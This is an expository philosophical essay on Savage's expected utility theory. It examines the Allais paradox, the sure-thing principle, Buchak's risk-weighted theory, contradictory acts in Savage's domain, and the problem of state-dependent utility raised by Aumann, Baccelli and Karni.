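Savage himself violated P2 when he first met the problem. Dietrich and colleagues recount how Allais posed it to him over lunch at a conference in Paris in May 1952. The prizes are much larger in the version Savage later published. Gamble 1 is a certain $500,000. Gamble 2 offers a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Gamble 3 offers an 11 per cent chance of $500,000, and Gamble 4 offers a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000. Savage immediately preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

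He later changed his mind by imagining the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets. In each pair, the second gamble pays nothing on ticket 1 and $2,500,000 on tickets 2 to 11, while tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he chooses. He therefore considered only the first eleven tickets, where both pairs offer the same choice between $500,000 outright and ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. Savage preferred the outright gift, so he still preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, but now also preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. Although his first answers still attracted him, he concluded that "I have corrected an error".

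It is not obvious what the error was. Savage admitted that in one sense preferences cannot be mistaken, and he used only an example to explain the sense in which they can. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

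Dietrich and colleagues observe that Savage never explains why one way of looking at the price, or at the gambles, is correct. A 90 per cent chance of winning nothing seems much like an 89 per cent chance, while a 1 per cent chance seems very different from no chance at all. The ticket table draws attention to the second comparison. But they defend his reasoning as coherent. Savage started from his preference for the first eleven tickets and applied a rule of inference that seemed right to him, rather than arguing that he should change his preference because rationality requires P2. This shows that someone can reason their way to obeying P2, but not that everyone who thinks carefully would do the same.

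### Redescribing the losing ticket

People who keep the original preferences can still try to satisfy P2 by arguing that the table leaves out something they care about. They can say that winning nothing on ticket 1 is worse in Gamble 2 than in Gamble 4, because in Gamble 2 they have given up a certain $2,400. If so, the two cells should contain different consequences, "$0 after passing up a sure $2,400" in Gamble 2 and "$0" in Gamble 4. Gambles 2 and 4 then no longer match on the first 34 tickets, so the preferences no longer violate P2.

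Expected utility can now reproduce the preferences. Suppose plain $0 has a utility of 0, $2,400 has 96, $2,500 has 100 and the new consequence has −100. An asterisk marks the gambles that contain the new consequence.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gamble 1** | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 | 96 |
| **Gamble 2\*** | $0 after passing up a sure $2,400 | $2,500 | $2,400 | 95.36 |
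| **Gamble 3** | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 | 32.64 |
| **Gamble 4** | $0 | $2,500 | $0 | 33 |
| **Gamble 4\*** | $0 after passing up a sure $2,400 | $2,500 | $0 | 32 |

The last row is there because P2 still applies. Gambles 1 and 2\* have the same prize on tickets 35 to 100. If we replace that prize with plain $0 in both, we get Gambles 3 and 4\*. So an agent who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2\* must also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4\*. Expected utility ranks both pairs the same way, with a difference of 0.64 in each.

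But Gamble 4\* is a contradictory act. On ticket 1, the agent gets $0 after passing up a sure $2,400. On tickets 35 to 100, it gets plain $0, which now has to mean $0 *without* having passed up a sure $2,400, or the two consequences would not be distinct. Whether the agent passed up a sure $2,400 depends on which other options were available, and those are the same whichever ticket comes up. So the description of the consequence on tickets 35 to 100 is false if a sure $2,400 was available, and the description on ticket 1 is false if it was not.

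Gamble 4\* therefore differs from the cook's spliced acts. Better information would allow the cook to use the bowl if the egg is good and the saucer if it is rotten, but no information, power or luck would allow anyone to carry out Gamble 4\*. We also could not discover the agent's attitude to Gamble 4\* by offering it. We could infer that attitude from the preference for Gamble 1 over Gamble 2\*, but only by assuming P2.

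Redescription causes similar trouble for the original Gamble 2, with plain $0 on ticket 1. An agent could receive this gamble if no sure prize were available. Yet P2 implies that anyone who prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 must prefer this version of Gamble 2 (expected utility 96.36) to Gamble 1 (expected utility 96). No one could face a choice between these two gambles, because turning down Gamble 1 means passing up a sure $2,400.

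The more familiar objection to redescription is that it makes the theory empty because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, we can make any preferences look consistent if we may distinguish consequences however we like. One response is to use expected utility to organise a description of what someone believes and wants, rather than as a test of rationality. Others, including Broome, limit the differences that a rational agent may care about. Regret at losing a certain $2,400 seems reasonable to care about, so a limit of this kind would probably allow the new consequence. Savage's domain would then include Gamble 4\* as well, since it contains every function from states to consequences. The same problem arises whenever the description of a consequence mentions what else the agent could have chosen.

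### Giving up P2

The case for P2 rests on the fact that only one state is actual. If one of tickets 35 to 100 comes up, it makes no difference whether the agent chose Gamble 1 or Gamble 2. If any other ticket comes up, the agent does not receive the prize on tickets 35 to 100, whatever it is. It is hard to see how that prize could be a reason to choose one gamble over the other.

Some philosophers reject P2 anyway. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that no plausible decision theory can satisfy the principle if its advice is to stay the same while the agent decides. Lara Buchak objects because of risk. She thinks an act's value as a means to the agent's ends can depend on features of the act as a whole, such as how bad its worst consequence is. On her view, a prize on tickets 35 to 100 can matter because it affects whether the act guarantees a good result.

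Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a theory in which preferences depend on the agent's attitude to risk as well as on its probabilities and utilities. Arrange an act's consequences from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The act's *risk-weighted expected utility* is

u(x₁) + r(p₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

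where r is a function that represents the agent's attitude to risk. The agent starts with the utility of the worst consequence and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example of a cautious agent, Rhoda, has r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that are not certain.

Suppose Rhoda assigns utilities of 0, 60 and 100 to winning nothing, $500,000 and $2,500,000. She agrees with Savage's first answers to Allais, while an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities prefers the gamble with the larger possible prize both times.

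| | Expected utility | Rhoda's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| **Gamble 1** | 60 | 60 |
| **Gamble 2** | 63.4 | 59.2 |
| **Gamble 3** | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| **Gamble 4** | 10 | 1 |

Rhoda does not need to redescribe anything, but the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed redescribing the consequences for her. His method includes in each consequence the act that produced it and adjusts the utilities until she maximises expected utility. Buchak had argued that every such method would either be inconsistent or let one attribute almost any beliefs and desires to the agent. Buchak accepts that Pettigrew's method avoids both problems.

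Her remaining objection is that the adjusted utilities do not measure anything recognisable. In one example, an act has four consequences with utilities of 3, 5, 5 and 6, which become 5.1, 5.5, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best consequence gets the lowest number. Subtracting 3 from each original utility only moves the zero point, which should not matter, yet the adjusted utilities become 0, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.2, and the best consequence no longer gets the lowest number. Pettigrew's method would also fill Savage's domain with contradictory acts. If a consequence is "$500,000 as a result of choosing Gamble 1", any other act that yields it is contradictory, because the consequence includes having chosen Gamble 1.

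Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that preferences like Rhoda's lead to bad decisions when she has to make several choices in a row. We can adapt the argument to Savage's tickets. Before Rhoda chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, someone offers her a dollar to find out whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, Gamble 2 has ten chances in eleven of paying $2,500,000. She will value it at about 82.6 and Gamble 1 at 60, so she will take Gamble 2. If it is not, both gambles pay $500,000.

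Rhoda can foresee this, so accepting the dollar amounts to choosing Gamble 2 plus a dollar, which she likes less than Gamble 1. She therefore refuses both the dollar and the information, and ends up with $500,000. If she had taken the dollar and then chosen Gamble 1, she would have had $500,001 whichever ticket came up. Her plan is *dominated*, meaning that another plan gives a better result in every state.

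Buchak replies that the better plan may not be available to Rhoda. If Rhoda cannot bind herself in advance, her later self will take Gamble 2, and at no time can she choose the whole plan. Her earlier and later selves are like two people who each do the best they can, given what the other will do, and still reach a result they both regret. If she can commit to a plan and stick to it, she will take the dollar and then choose Gamble 1, and no problem arises. Buchak grants that her view cannot be combined with both the claim that Rhoda must treat her future choices as settled and the claim that rationality forbids a dominated series of choices.

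Briggs also objects that Rhoda will find it harder to simplify her decisions. An expected utility maximiser can group several states, work out the value of an act across them, and use that value in a larger problem. For Rhoda, the value of part of an act can depend on what happens in the rest of it. Buchak answers that Rhoda can still safely group states whose consequences are next to each other in the order from worst to best. Rhoda might, for instance, separate all the disastrous states from all the harmless ones. Buchak concedes that other groupings will not work.

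The argument about plans is the stronger of Briggs's two objections, since a rational agent might have to put up with harder calculations. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports P2 only for acts that someone could offer the agent at some stage. Suppose an agent prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2\* but prefers Gamble 4\* to Gamble 3. These preferences violate P2, but they will never lead the agent to follow a dominated plan, because no one can offer the agent Gamble 4\*.

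## Acts that could not exist

Some of the impossible acts in Savage's domain would only require causes to work differently. Others, such as Gamble 4\*, contradict themselves because the description of a consequence names a state or mentions what would otherwise have happened.

### Causally impossible acts

Suppose someone is about to toss a coin, and the consequences she cares about include fine weather and rain tomorrow. One function in Savage's domain gives her fine weather if the coin lands heads and rain if it lands tails. Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that a coin toss cannot determine the weather. The act involves no contradiction, since a coin may land heads the day before fine weather, but nothing she could choose would make the weather depend on the coin.

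To rank this act, she has to imagine someone offering it to her, and so imagine a world in which causes work differently from how she thinks they do. This is awkward for Savage, who wants to use her ranking to find out what she actually believes. We can still describe a world in which she would have this option, perhaps because someone has connected the coin to a machine that controls the clouds, but we cannot describe a world in which she would have the option of a contradictory act.

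### Consequences that name a state

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has to buy either lemonade or cocoa for the weekend without knowing the weather. She prefers lemonade if it is hot and cocoa if it is cold. If the only consequences are "lemonade" and "cocoa", her preferences violate P3, because learning the weather can reverse her ranking of the two.

No utilities for the two drinks can represent her preferences either. She most prefers the act that gives her lemonade if it is hot and cocoa if it is cold. The expected utility of that act is an average of u(lemonade) and u(cocoa), so it cannot be higher than both.

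The Encyclopedia's remedy is to include the weather in the consequences. This gives four consequences, and so 4² = 16 functions from the two states to the consequences. In the table, the row gives the consequence if it is hot and the column gives the consequence if it is cold.

| Hot ↓ / Cold → | lemonade in cold weather | cocoa in cold weather | lemonade in hot weather | cocoa in hot weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
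| **lemonade in hot weather** | always lemonade | lemonade if hot, cocoa if cold | constant | · |
| **cocoa in hot weather** | cocoa if hot, lemonade if cold | always cocoa | · | constant |
| **lemonade in cold weather** | constant | · | · | · |
| **cocoa in cold weather** | · | constant | · | · |

Only the four acts in the top left corner are consistent. The other twelve, which include all four constant acts, assign a hot-weather drink to a cold day, a cold-weather drink to a hot day, or both. A machine that controls the weather would not make them consistent. If it warmed a cold day so that she could drink her lemonade in the heat, the day would be hot, and the cold state would not obtain.

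She already had the four consistent acts when the consequences were simply "lemonade" and "cocoa". Adding the weather to the consequences lets them reflect her preferences, but the only new acts in the domain are twelve contradictory ones.

The proportion gets worse as the number of states grows. Suppose there are n states, and each has k consequences that can occur only in that state. There are then nk consequences and (nk)ⁿ functions. A consistent function has to choose one of the k suitable consequences in each state, so there are kⁿ of these, and their share of the total is

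kⁿ / (nk)ⁿ = 1 / nⁿ.

The share of functions that are consistent does not depend on the number of drinks. It is one in 27 with three states and one in ten billion with ten. If the shopper would also enjoy lemonade more when a friend who loves it visits, she needs four states and eight consequences, and only 16 of the 4,096 functions are consistent.

The coin that Savage uses to satisfy P6 further reduces the share of functions that are consistent. Ten tosses turn the shopper's two kinds of weather into 2,048 states. She does not care how the coin lands, so the original four consequences are still enough. Only one function in 2²⁰⁴⁸, a 617-digit number, is then consistent.

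The damage to Savage's theory depends less on these shares than on which acts are contradictory, because his proof relies on some functions much more than on others. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, observes that splicing two consistent acts always produces another consistent act. So P2 still constrains the shopper's preferences among her four consistent acts. If she prefers always having lemonade to having cocoa only when it is hot, she must also prefer having lemonade only when it is hot to always having cocoa. But P3 relies on constant acts and P4 relies on staking the same prizes on different events, and the consistent acts provide neither.

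A consequence can require a particular state even if its description doesn't mention that state. One consequence in Savage's omelette table is a five-egg omelette with one good egg destroyed. If the sixth egg is rotten, the only five good eggs are in the omelette, so no good egg was destroyed. Six of the cook's 36 acts assign this consequence to "rotten", so those six acts are contradictory.

In other cases, whether the act could exist depends on how we read the description of its consequence. A neighbour with a spare egg could provide *a* six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. But *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu 2015) takes the consequence to be an omelette made from the six eggs in the story, with the sixth one good, and a neighbour's egg could not produce that.

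### Consequences that mention what might have happened

A consequence may also depend on what the same act would have led to in another state. The standard example comes from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond 1967). *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) discusses a version in which a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal rights to it. The hospital can give the kidney to either patient outright or toss a fair coin to decide.

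| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann outright** | Ann | Ann |
| **Bob outright** | Bob | Bob |
| **Toss** | Ann | Bob |
| **Reverse toss** | Bob | Ann |

Many people would prefer the toss to giving the kidney to either patient outright, because the patient who loses then at least had a chance. Expected utility cannot represent this preference if the only consequences are "Ann" and "Bob". The toss has an expected utility of

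0.5 u(Ann) + 0.5 u(Bob),

which cannot be greater than both u(Ann) and u(Bob). The shopper who wanted her drink to match the weather ran into the same arithmetic.

The preference also conflicts with P2. The toss and "Ann outright" both give Ann the kidney on heads. If we change that shared consequence to "Bob", the toss becomes "Bob outright" and "Ann outright" becomes the reverse toss. Under P2, anyone who prefers the toss to "Ann outright" must therefore prefer "Bob outright" to the reverse toss, even though the two tosses are equally fair. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that giving up P2 in favour of Buchak's theory would not help, because her risk-weighted expected utility cannot rank a lottery above all of its prizes either.

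Broome's remedy, as with the Allais gambles, is to describe the consequences more fully. Ann getting the kidney through a fair toss is then a different consequence from Ann getting it outright, and the same goes for Bob. If the fair consequences have a utility of 1 and the others 0, the toss has an expected utility of 1 and giving the kidney to either patient outright has an expected utility of 0.

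There are again four consequences and 16 functions, and only the four acts in the table are consistent. One of the other twelve is the constant act under which Ann gets the kidney through a fair toss whichever way the coin lands. Her winning a fair toss is consistent with heads and with tails taken separately, but if she gets the kidney on both, Bob never had a chance and the toss was not fair.

Bradley and Stefánsson report that Broome recognised this conflict with the Rectangular Field Assumption. They also object that calling a consequence "fair" does not explain what makes it fair. Their own explanation refers to what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. This makes the contradiction harder to avoid, because an act already specifies what happens in that case.

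Unlike the shopper, the hospital cannot freely splice its consistent acts. If an act follows the toss on heads and "Ann outright" on tails, its consequence on heads is that Ann wins a fair toss, even though she would also have received the kidney on tails. No two of the hospital's four consistent acts now share a consequence on either side of the coin, so P2 does not directly restrict how the hospital ranks them. The fuller descriptions protect P2 from the counterexample, but P2 can now apply only to comparisons that involve contradictory acts.

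### How the postulates conflict with the domain

These examples support a general argument against combining Savage's postulates with his domain:

1. P2 and P3 are reasonable only if the description of each consequence includes everything that matters to the agent.
2. Such a description often includes the state, or what would have happened in other states.
3. The Rectangular Field Assumption puts every consequence in every state.
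4. So the more we add to the descriptions to make the postulates reasonable, the more contradictory acts the agent has to rank.

An agent's preferences over all 16 of the shopper's functions could satisfy P2 and P3, so the argument does not show that Savage's postulates are inconsistent. The difficulty is that the postulates and the domain are both supposed to be reasonable under the same description of the consequences. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) reads P3 as a constraint on how we specify consequences and states rather than as a requirement of rationality. This reading makes P3 easier to accept, but the conflict remains because consequences specific enough to satisfy the constraint cannot occur in every state.

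In at least one example, Savage accepted that consequences need full descriptions. A person is going on a picnic with friends and can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racquet, but not both, and does not know whether the picnic will be near water. She can own either item wherever the picnic is, but which she would rather own depends on the location. As Gaifman and Liu recount, Savage therefore replaced the two possessions with consequences such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racquet while the friends swim. These better describe what she cares about, but she cannot sit on a beach if the picnic is beside a tennis court.

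It is also hard to know how much detail a consequence should include. Broome notes that someone taking the refreshing swim might get cramp and drown. How much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are, so even this consequence contains some uncertainty. Broome suggests that complete possible worlds might serve as consequences, though he grants that a rougher distinction often works in practice. A complete world includes everything about the state, so each one fits exactly one state, and the share of consistent functions is exactly 1/nⁿ.

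### Coarser consequences

One could resist the argument by denying that so much matters. Perhaps a rational hospital should care only about who receives the kidney. Bradley and Stefánsson call this kind of view *ethical actualism*, on which only what actually happens matters, not what might have happened. They find a defence of it in the economist Paul Samuelson, who used it to argue for a principle like P2. Ethical actualism would remove the need to mention fairness, but it would also give the hospital no reason to toss the coin. It also doesn't resolve the shopper's case, since the heat in which she drinks her lemonade is part of what actually happens.

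Another approach is to accept that all these things matter, but describe consequences in terms that apply equally well in any state. For example, one could replace each consequence in the omelette table with the sum of money that the cook thinks equally good. Gaifman and Liu doubt that this makes sense for someone whose task is to finish an omelette. They also think it gives up the main attraction of Savage's theory, which is that it can deal with consequences other than winning or losing money and goods.

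Money can also be worth more in one state than in another. In Bradley's example, someone usually prefers £100 to a case of wine, but prefers the wine if inflation is high. To satisfy P3, the consequence has to be something like "£100 when inflation is low". The domain then includes an act that yields that consequence when inflation is high.

The mathematician Robert Aumann objected to the impossible acts in Savage's theory, and Savage suggested in a 1971 letter to him that a consequence is ultimately an experience. Bradley interprets this to mean that if what matters about an event is how it feels, the agent need not care which state produced the feeling. Bradley replies that the state still matters, since he would generally rather be amused than saddened, but not if a close friend had just died.

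Savage could answer that amusement at such a time would feel different, perhaps because of guilt, and so would be a different experience. That answer might work for someone who cares only about how life feels. But Savage's theory is supposed to cover anything that matters to the agent, and people care about things they will never experience, as buyers of life insurance do. Bradley points out that a payment while the buyer is alive is a different consequence from a payment after the buyer's death, and "paid and dead" cannot occur in any state in which the buyer is alive.

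A neutral description of consequences may require a lot of work, as in the case of health insurance. The value of an income can depend on one's health, and Savage would have us describe the consequences so that their value does not. Bradley lists some of what this description would have to include, such as help from friends and family, services from the state and charities, and the buyer's psychological well-being. He thinks we can rarely give such a description. A longer description also requires more states, because the state has to determine everything in the description.

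Even simple consequences can lead to contradictions if the states are detailed enough. Schipper considers someone who can own a firm or not, where either option may yield $100 or nothing. He defines a state as a list of what each option would yield, so there are four states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own the firm** | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| **Don't own it** | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

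There are 2⁴ = 16 functions from these states to the two amounts. Schipper counts only four of them as coherent, because a coherent act must yield $100 in State 1 and nothing in State 4. Both constant acts fail this test. The outcome "$100" doesn't refer to any state, but State 4 is defined as one in which no option yields $100.

Schipper argues that a stranger offering $100 in State 4 would not solve the problem, because accepting the money would be a third option and the states would have to specify what it yields as well. There would then be eight states, and in one of them all three options would yield nothing. However many options we add, two states leave no choice about the consequence, so exactly a quarter of the functions are coherent. Calling the states s₁ to s₄ without saying what they contain would make the problem harder to see, but Schipper argues that it would not remove it.

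### Small worlds

Savage did not expect anyone to list complete possible worlds. He distinguished the *grand world*, whose description leaves out nothing that matters to the agent, from *small worlds*, which are deliberately simplified models of it. *Making decisions in large worlds* describes the two proverbs he used to mark the limits of his theory. In a small world you can always "look before you leap", but in a large one there are some bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) stresses that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world.

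Foreseeing every possible result of a choice does not by itself prevent contradictions. The shopper, who has two states and two drinks, can do this, but 12 of her 16 functions are still contradictory. A small world avoids the problem only if each consequence also has the same value in every state. Savage's bet on the brown and white eggs comes close, since a dollar is worth much the same to the winner whichever egg is good.

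In most decisions, leaving the state out of the consequences can change the answer. To put numbers on Bradley's health insurance example, suppose the buyer has a 10 per cent chance of poor health and the small world describes consequences only by annual income.

| | Good health | Poor health | Average income | Average value if money is worth twice as much in poor health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Buy insurance** | £37,000 | £30,000 | £36,300 | 39,300 |
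| **Don't buy** | £40,000 | £10,000 | £37,000 | 38,000 |

If every pound is worth the same, the buyer does better on average without insurance. But someone in poor health may have to pay for things they used to do for themselves. If each pound is then worth twice as much, buying insurance is the better choice. Someone else might enjoy money only half as much when ill, and should not buy insurance. The small world describes these two people's options in the same way. To tell them apart, we need consequences such as "£30,000 in poor health", and Savage's domain will then include acts that assign that consequence to good health as well.

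Leaving out an unlikely state can also matter. Schipper shows this with a problem from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on green, but would rather win it on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". These preferences violate P2, since the two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on blue.

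Suppose, however, that a participant does not fully trust the experimenter. She thinks there are 30 balls of each colour and one brown ball, which would pay out on the first bet in the first pair and on "green or blue" in the second. Her expected winnings are then about $34 against $33 in the first pair and $67 against $66 in the second, so her choices fit expected utility after all. Schipper concludes that choices alone cannot show whether someone has violated a postulate, because that depends on which states they had in mind.

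Savage thought that his theory could still apply to a small world if it resembled the grand world closely enough. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that, without a full description, the act with the highest expected utility in a small world is not guaranteed to have the highest expected utility in the grand world. Savage's theorem derives the grand world's probabilities and utilities from preferences over all of its functions, including the contradictory ones, so if he uses those numbers to justify a small world, the same problem arises in the grand world.

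Savage could instead rely on ordinary judgement to decide when a small world is good enough, as people do whenever they simplify a decision. That would avoid the contradictory acts, but his theorem could not justify the judgement. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem includes everything relevant to the agent. The theory therefore provides no way to tell whether the description is legitimate.

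## Constant acts and the meaning of the derived probabilities

Savage's proof uses constant acts to rank consequences and to measure their utilities. They also settle whether an agent favors a bet because it thinks the bet likely to win or because the prize would be worth more to it in the states where the bet wins, which his postulates leave open. Savage rules out the second explanation by treating each constant act as equally good in every state. He has to do this because he can infer probabilities from bets only if the prize would be worth the same to the agent whichever event occurred. Gaifman and Liu describe this as reducing a consequence to its personal value, which can then be moved freely between states.

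The consequence of a constant act might still be worth more in some states than in others, which is called *state-dependent* utility. P3 and P4 exclude some forms of it. P3 requires the cook to rank the omelettes the same way in both states. Given the other postulates, P4 also requires the differences in value between omelettes to keep the same proportions. If a five-egg omelette is four fifths of the way in value from a ruined omelette to a six-egg one when the egg is good, it must also be four fifths of the way when the egg is rotten. But the difference in value between a ruined omelette and a six-egg one could still be nine times as large in one state as in the other.

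### One ranking, many probabilities

Suppose an expert on a foreign country's politics bets on its next election, which either the government or the opposition will win. Her preferences fit a probability of 0.5 for each result and a utility u that does not depend on who wins. They fit a probability of 0.8 for the government equally well, if a prize is worth 0.625u to her when the government wins and 2.5u when the opposition does. Perhaps she would lose her job under the opposition and need the money more.

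The table shows four of her possible bets. Winning nothing has a u of 0, the small prize 40 and the large prize 100.

| Government wins | Opposition wins | Probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 | Probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| large prize | nothing | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 | 0.8 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 50 |
| nothing | large prize | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 250 = 50 |
| small prize | small prize | 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 | 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 100 = 40 |
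| large prize | small prize | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 | 0.8 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 100 = 70 |

The two columns agree for every other act as well, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. The same method works for any number of states. Let p and u be the probability and utility that Savage derives, and let q be any other probability that is positive in every state. If we define a state-dependent utility

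vₛ(x) = [p(s) / q(s)] · u(x),

then

Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) · vₛ(f(s))

for every act f. The agent's preferences therefore fix only the product of probability and utility in each state. Even these products have an arbitrary unit, and we can add a constant to all of them in any one state, since this changes the total for every act by the same amount.

Adding impossible acts does not help. The reverse bet distinguished the two cooks earlier only because neither cook's utility for an outcome depended on the state of the egg. A third cook might think the egg is as likely to be rotten as good, and have utilities that are 1.8 times the first cook's if it is good and 0.2 times the first cook's if it is rotten. This cook gives each of the 36 acts the same expected utility as the first cook, who thinks the egg is 90 per cent likely to be good. Savage's theorem still holds, since only one probability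 fits the agent's preferences if the utility function has to be the same in every state.

Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, explains how little we can conclude about an agent's beliefs without that proviso. If there are finitely many states, we can attribute the same probabilities to every agent who satisfies the postulates, for instance by treating all the states as equally likely, and explain all their disagreements by differences in utility. We can conclude only that an agent gives positive probability to every event that is not null. We cannot conclude that the agent thinks a null event impossible, because it may not care what it gets if that event occurs.

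Rescaling preserves more of the utilities than of the probabilities. Within any non-null state, it multiplies every difference in utility by the same number, so the five-egg omelette stays four fifths of the way up the utility scale. The agent's choices show what it wants given each state, but not how much more it matters to get what it wants in one state than in another.

The choice of what to treat as constant can change the derived probabilities. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, adapts an example from the statistician Mark Schervish and colleagues in which prizes come in two currencies. Suppose a crown is worth one mark if some event occurs and half a mark if it does not. Suppose also that an agent who values money in proportion to the amount is indifferent between winning 100 crowns if the event occurs and winning 100 crowns if it does not. If we treat crowns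 as equally good either way, the agent's probability for the event is one half. In marks, however, the first bet pays 100 if the event occurs and the second pays 50 if it does not. If we treat marks as equally good either way, the agent's probability is one third. The agent's opinion of the event surely doesn't depend on which currency we use to describe its winnings.

### Aumann's letter to Savage

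Aumann raised the problem in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987. In Aumann's example, a man loves his wife so much that his life would be less worth living without her. She is ill and needs a dangerous operation. He can bet $100 either on her survival or on the toss of a coin. He thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but he would still rather bet on her survival, because if he bets on the coin, he might win the money after she has died.

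Suppose $100 is worth 100 to the husband if his wife lives and 50 if she dies. The bet on her survival is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, and the bet on the coin is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 50 = 37.5. Savage would have to infer that the husband gives her a two-thirds chance of surviving. Aumann concluded that the example contains no consequences in Savage's sense, since the value of everything the husband might receive depends on whether his wife is alive.

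Savage replied that the difficulties were serious, but that he was prepared to live with them until something better came along. He proposed including the wife's fate in the consequences, so that the husband receives "$100 and my wife has died" instead of $100. He admitted that this way of talking might seem grotesque. On the same principle, he said, he would not mind being hanged, as long as it did no damage to his health or reputation. This treats the hanging itself as a harmless event and assigns all the harm to its consequences.

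This does give a reason to treat constant acts as equally good in every state. If a consequence includes everything that matters to the husband, nothing else could make it better in one state than in another. But this reason comes from the meaning of "consequence", not from his choices, and it requires him to rank the contradictory acts described earlier.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, also objects that Savage's solution can explain away any apparent violation of P3 and P4, although an agent's preferences are supposed to be able to violate these conditions. If we always respond by adding the state to the consequences, no violation can show that an agent has state-dependent utility. Yet economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

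Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2020) raise a related problem in *States and Contingencies: How to Understand Savage Without Anyone Being Hanged*. States that resolve all uncertainty can make an agent's preferences impossible to observe. They propose using coarser "contingencies" instead, which need not resolve everything but for which preferences are observable, at least in principle. Someone could then offer Aumann's husband real bets, but the prizes would be ordinary ones such as money, whose value to him could still depend on whether his wife had survived.

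### When the postulates give no warning

Baccelli develops the example by supposing that the husband, Mr. Smith, is a surgeon and that his wife wants his honest opinion before she agrees to the operation. She asks a decision theorist to find it out by offering him bets. If she survives, Mr. Smith will value x dollars at x. The table shows four ways he might value the same money if she dies.

| If she dies, he will | Value of $x if she dies | His probability that she survives | What his bets suggest |
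|---|---|---|---|
| become cautious | √x | 1/2 | the answer changes with the size of the prize |
| renounce worldly goods | −x | 2/3 | her death is less probable than an impossible event |
| care about nothing | the same for every x | 1/2 | she is certain to survive |
| enjoy everything half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | she has a 2/3 chance of surviving |

The cautious husband violates P4. Suppose he thinks there is one chance in ten that his wife will survive and be home within a week. He would rather stake a $100 prize on her survival than on her death, since the first bet is worth 10 to him and the second 5. But he would rather stake a $9 prize on her death, since the bet on her survival is then worth 0.9 and the bet on her death 1.5.

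The husband who would renounce worldly goods violates P3, because he prefers more money overall but less if his wife dies. He also violates P7, although Baccelli says that he violates no other postulate. He would rather have $100 if she lives and nothing if she dies (worth 66.7) than $100 for certain (worth 33.3), even though neither possible prize is better than a certain $100. Hartmann later proved that P3 follows from P1, P2, P4 and P7, so anyone who violates P3 must violate at least one of those too.

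In these two cases, the decision theorist would at least notice that something was wrong, but the other two husbands satisfy every postulate. Their preferences look just like those of a man who values money equally in either case and is sure, or fairly confident, that his wife will live, so no further bet on the result would expose the mistake. If the decision theorist reports that Mr. Smith gives his wife a two-thirds chance, she might agree to an operation that she would refuse if she knew he actually gave her one half.

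### Karni's objection

The economist Edi Karni has pressed this objection for decades. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Karni (2008) argues that a theory based on choice should be judged by choices alone, since only choices could refute it. Savage's probability is unique only because he adopts the convention that constant acts have constant utility. His postulates do not imply this convention, and no choice could refute it, because every agent who satisfies the postulates can be described in one way that follows the convention and in many ways that do not, and all these descriptions predict the same choices.

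Karni concludes that even if an agent really has numerical degrees of belief and its choices satisfy the postulates, we could not test whether the probabilities Savage derives are the agent's own. Stricter postulates would not help, because any condition on preferences among acts is satisfied under all of these descriptions or none. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues, whom Baccelli quotes, call state-independent utility "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts".

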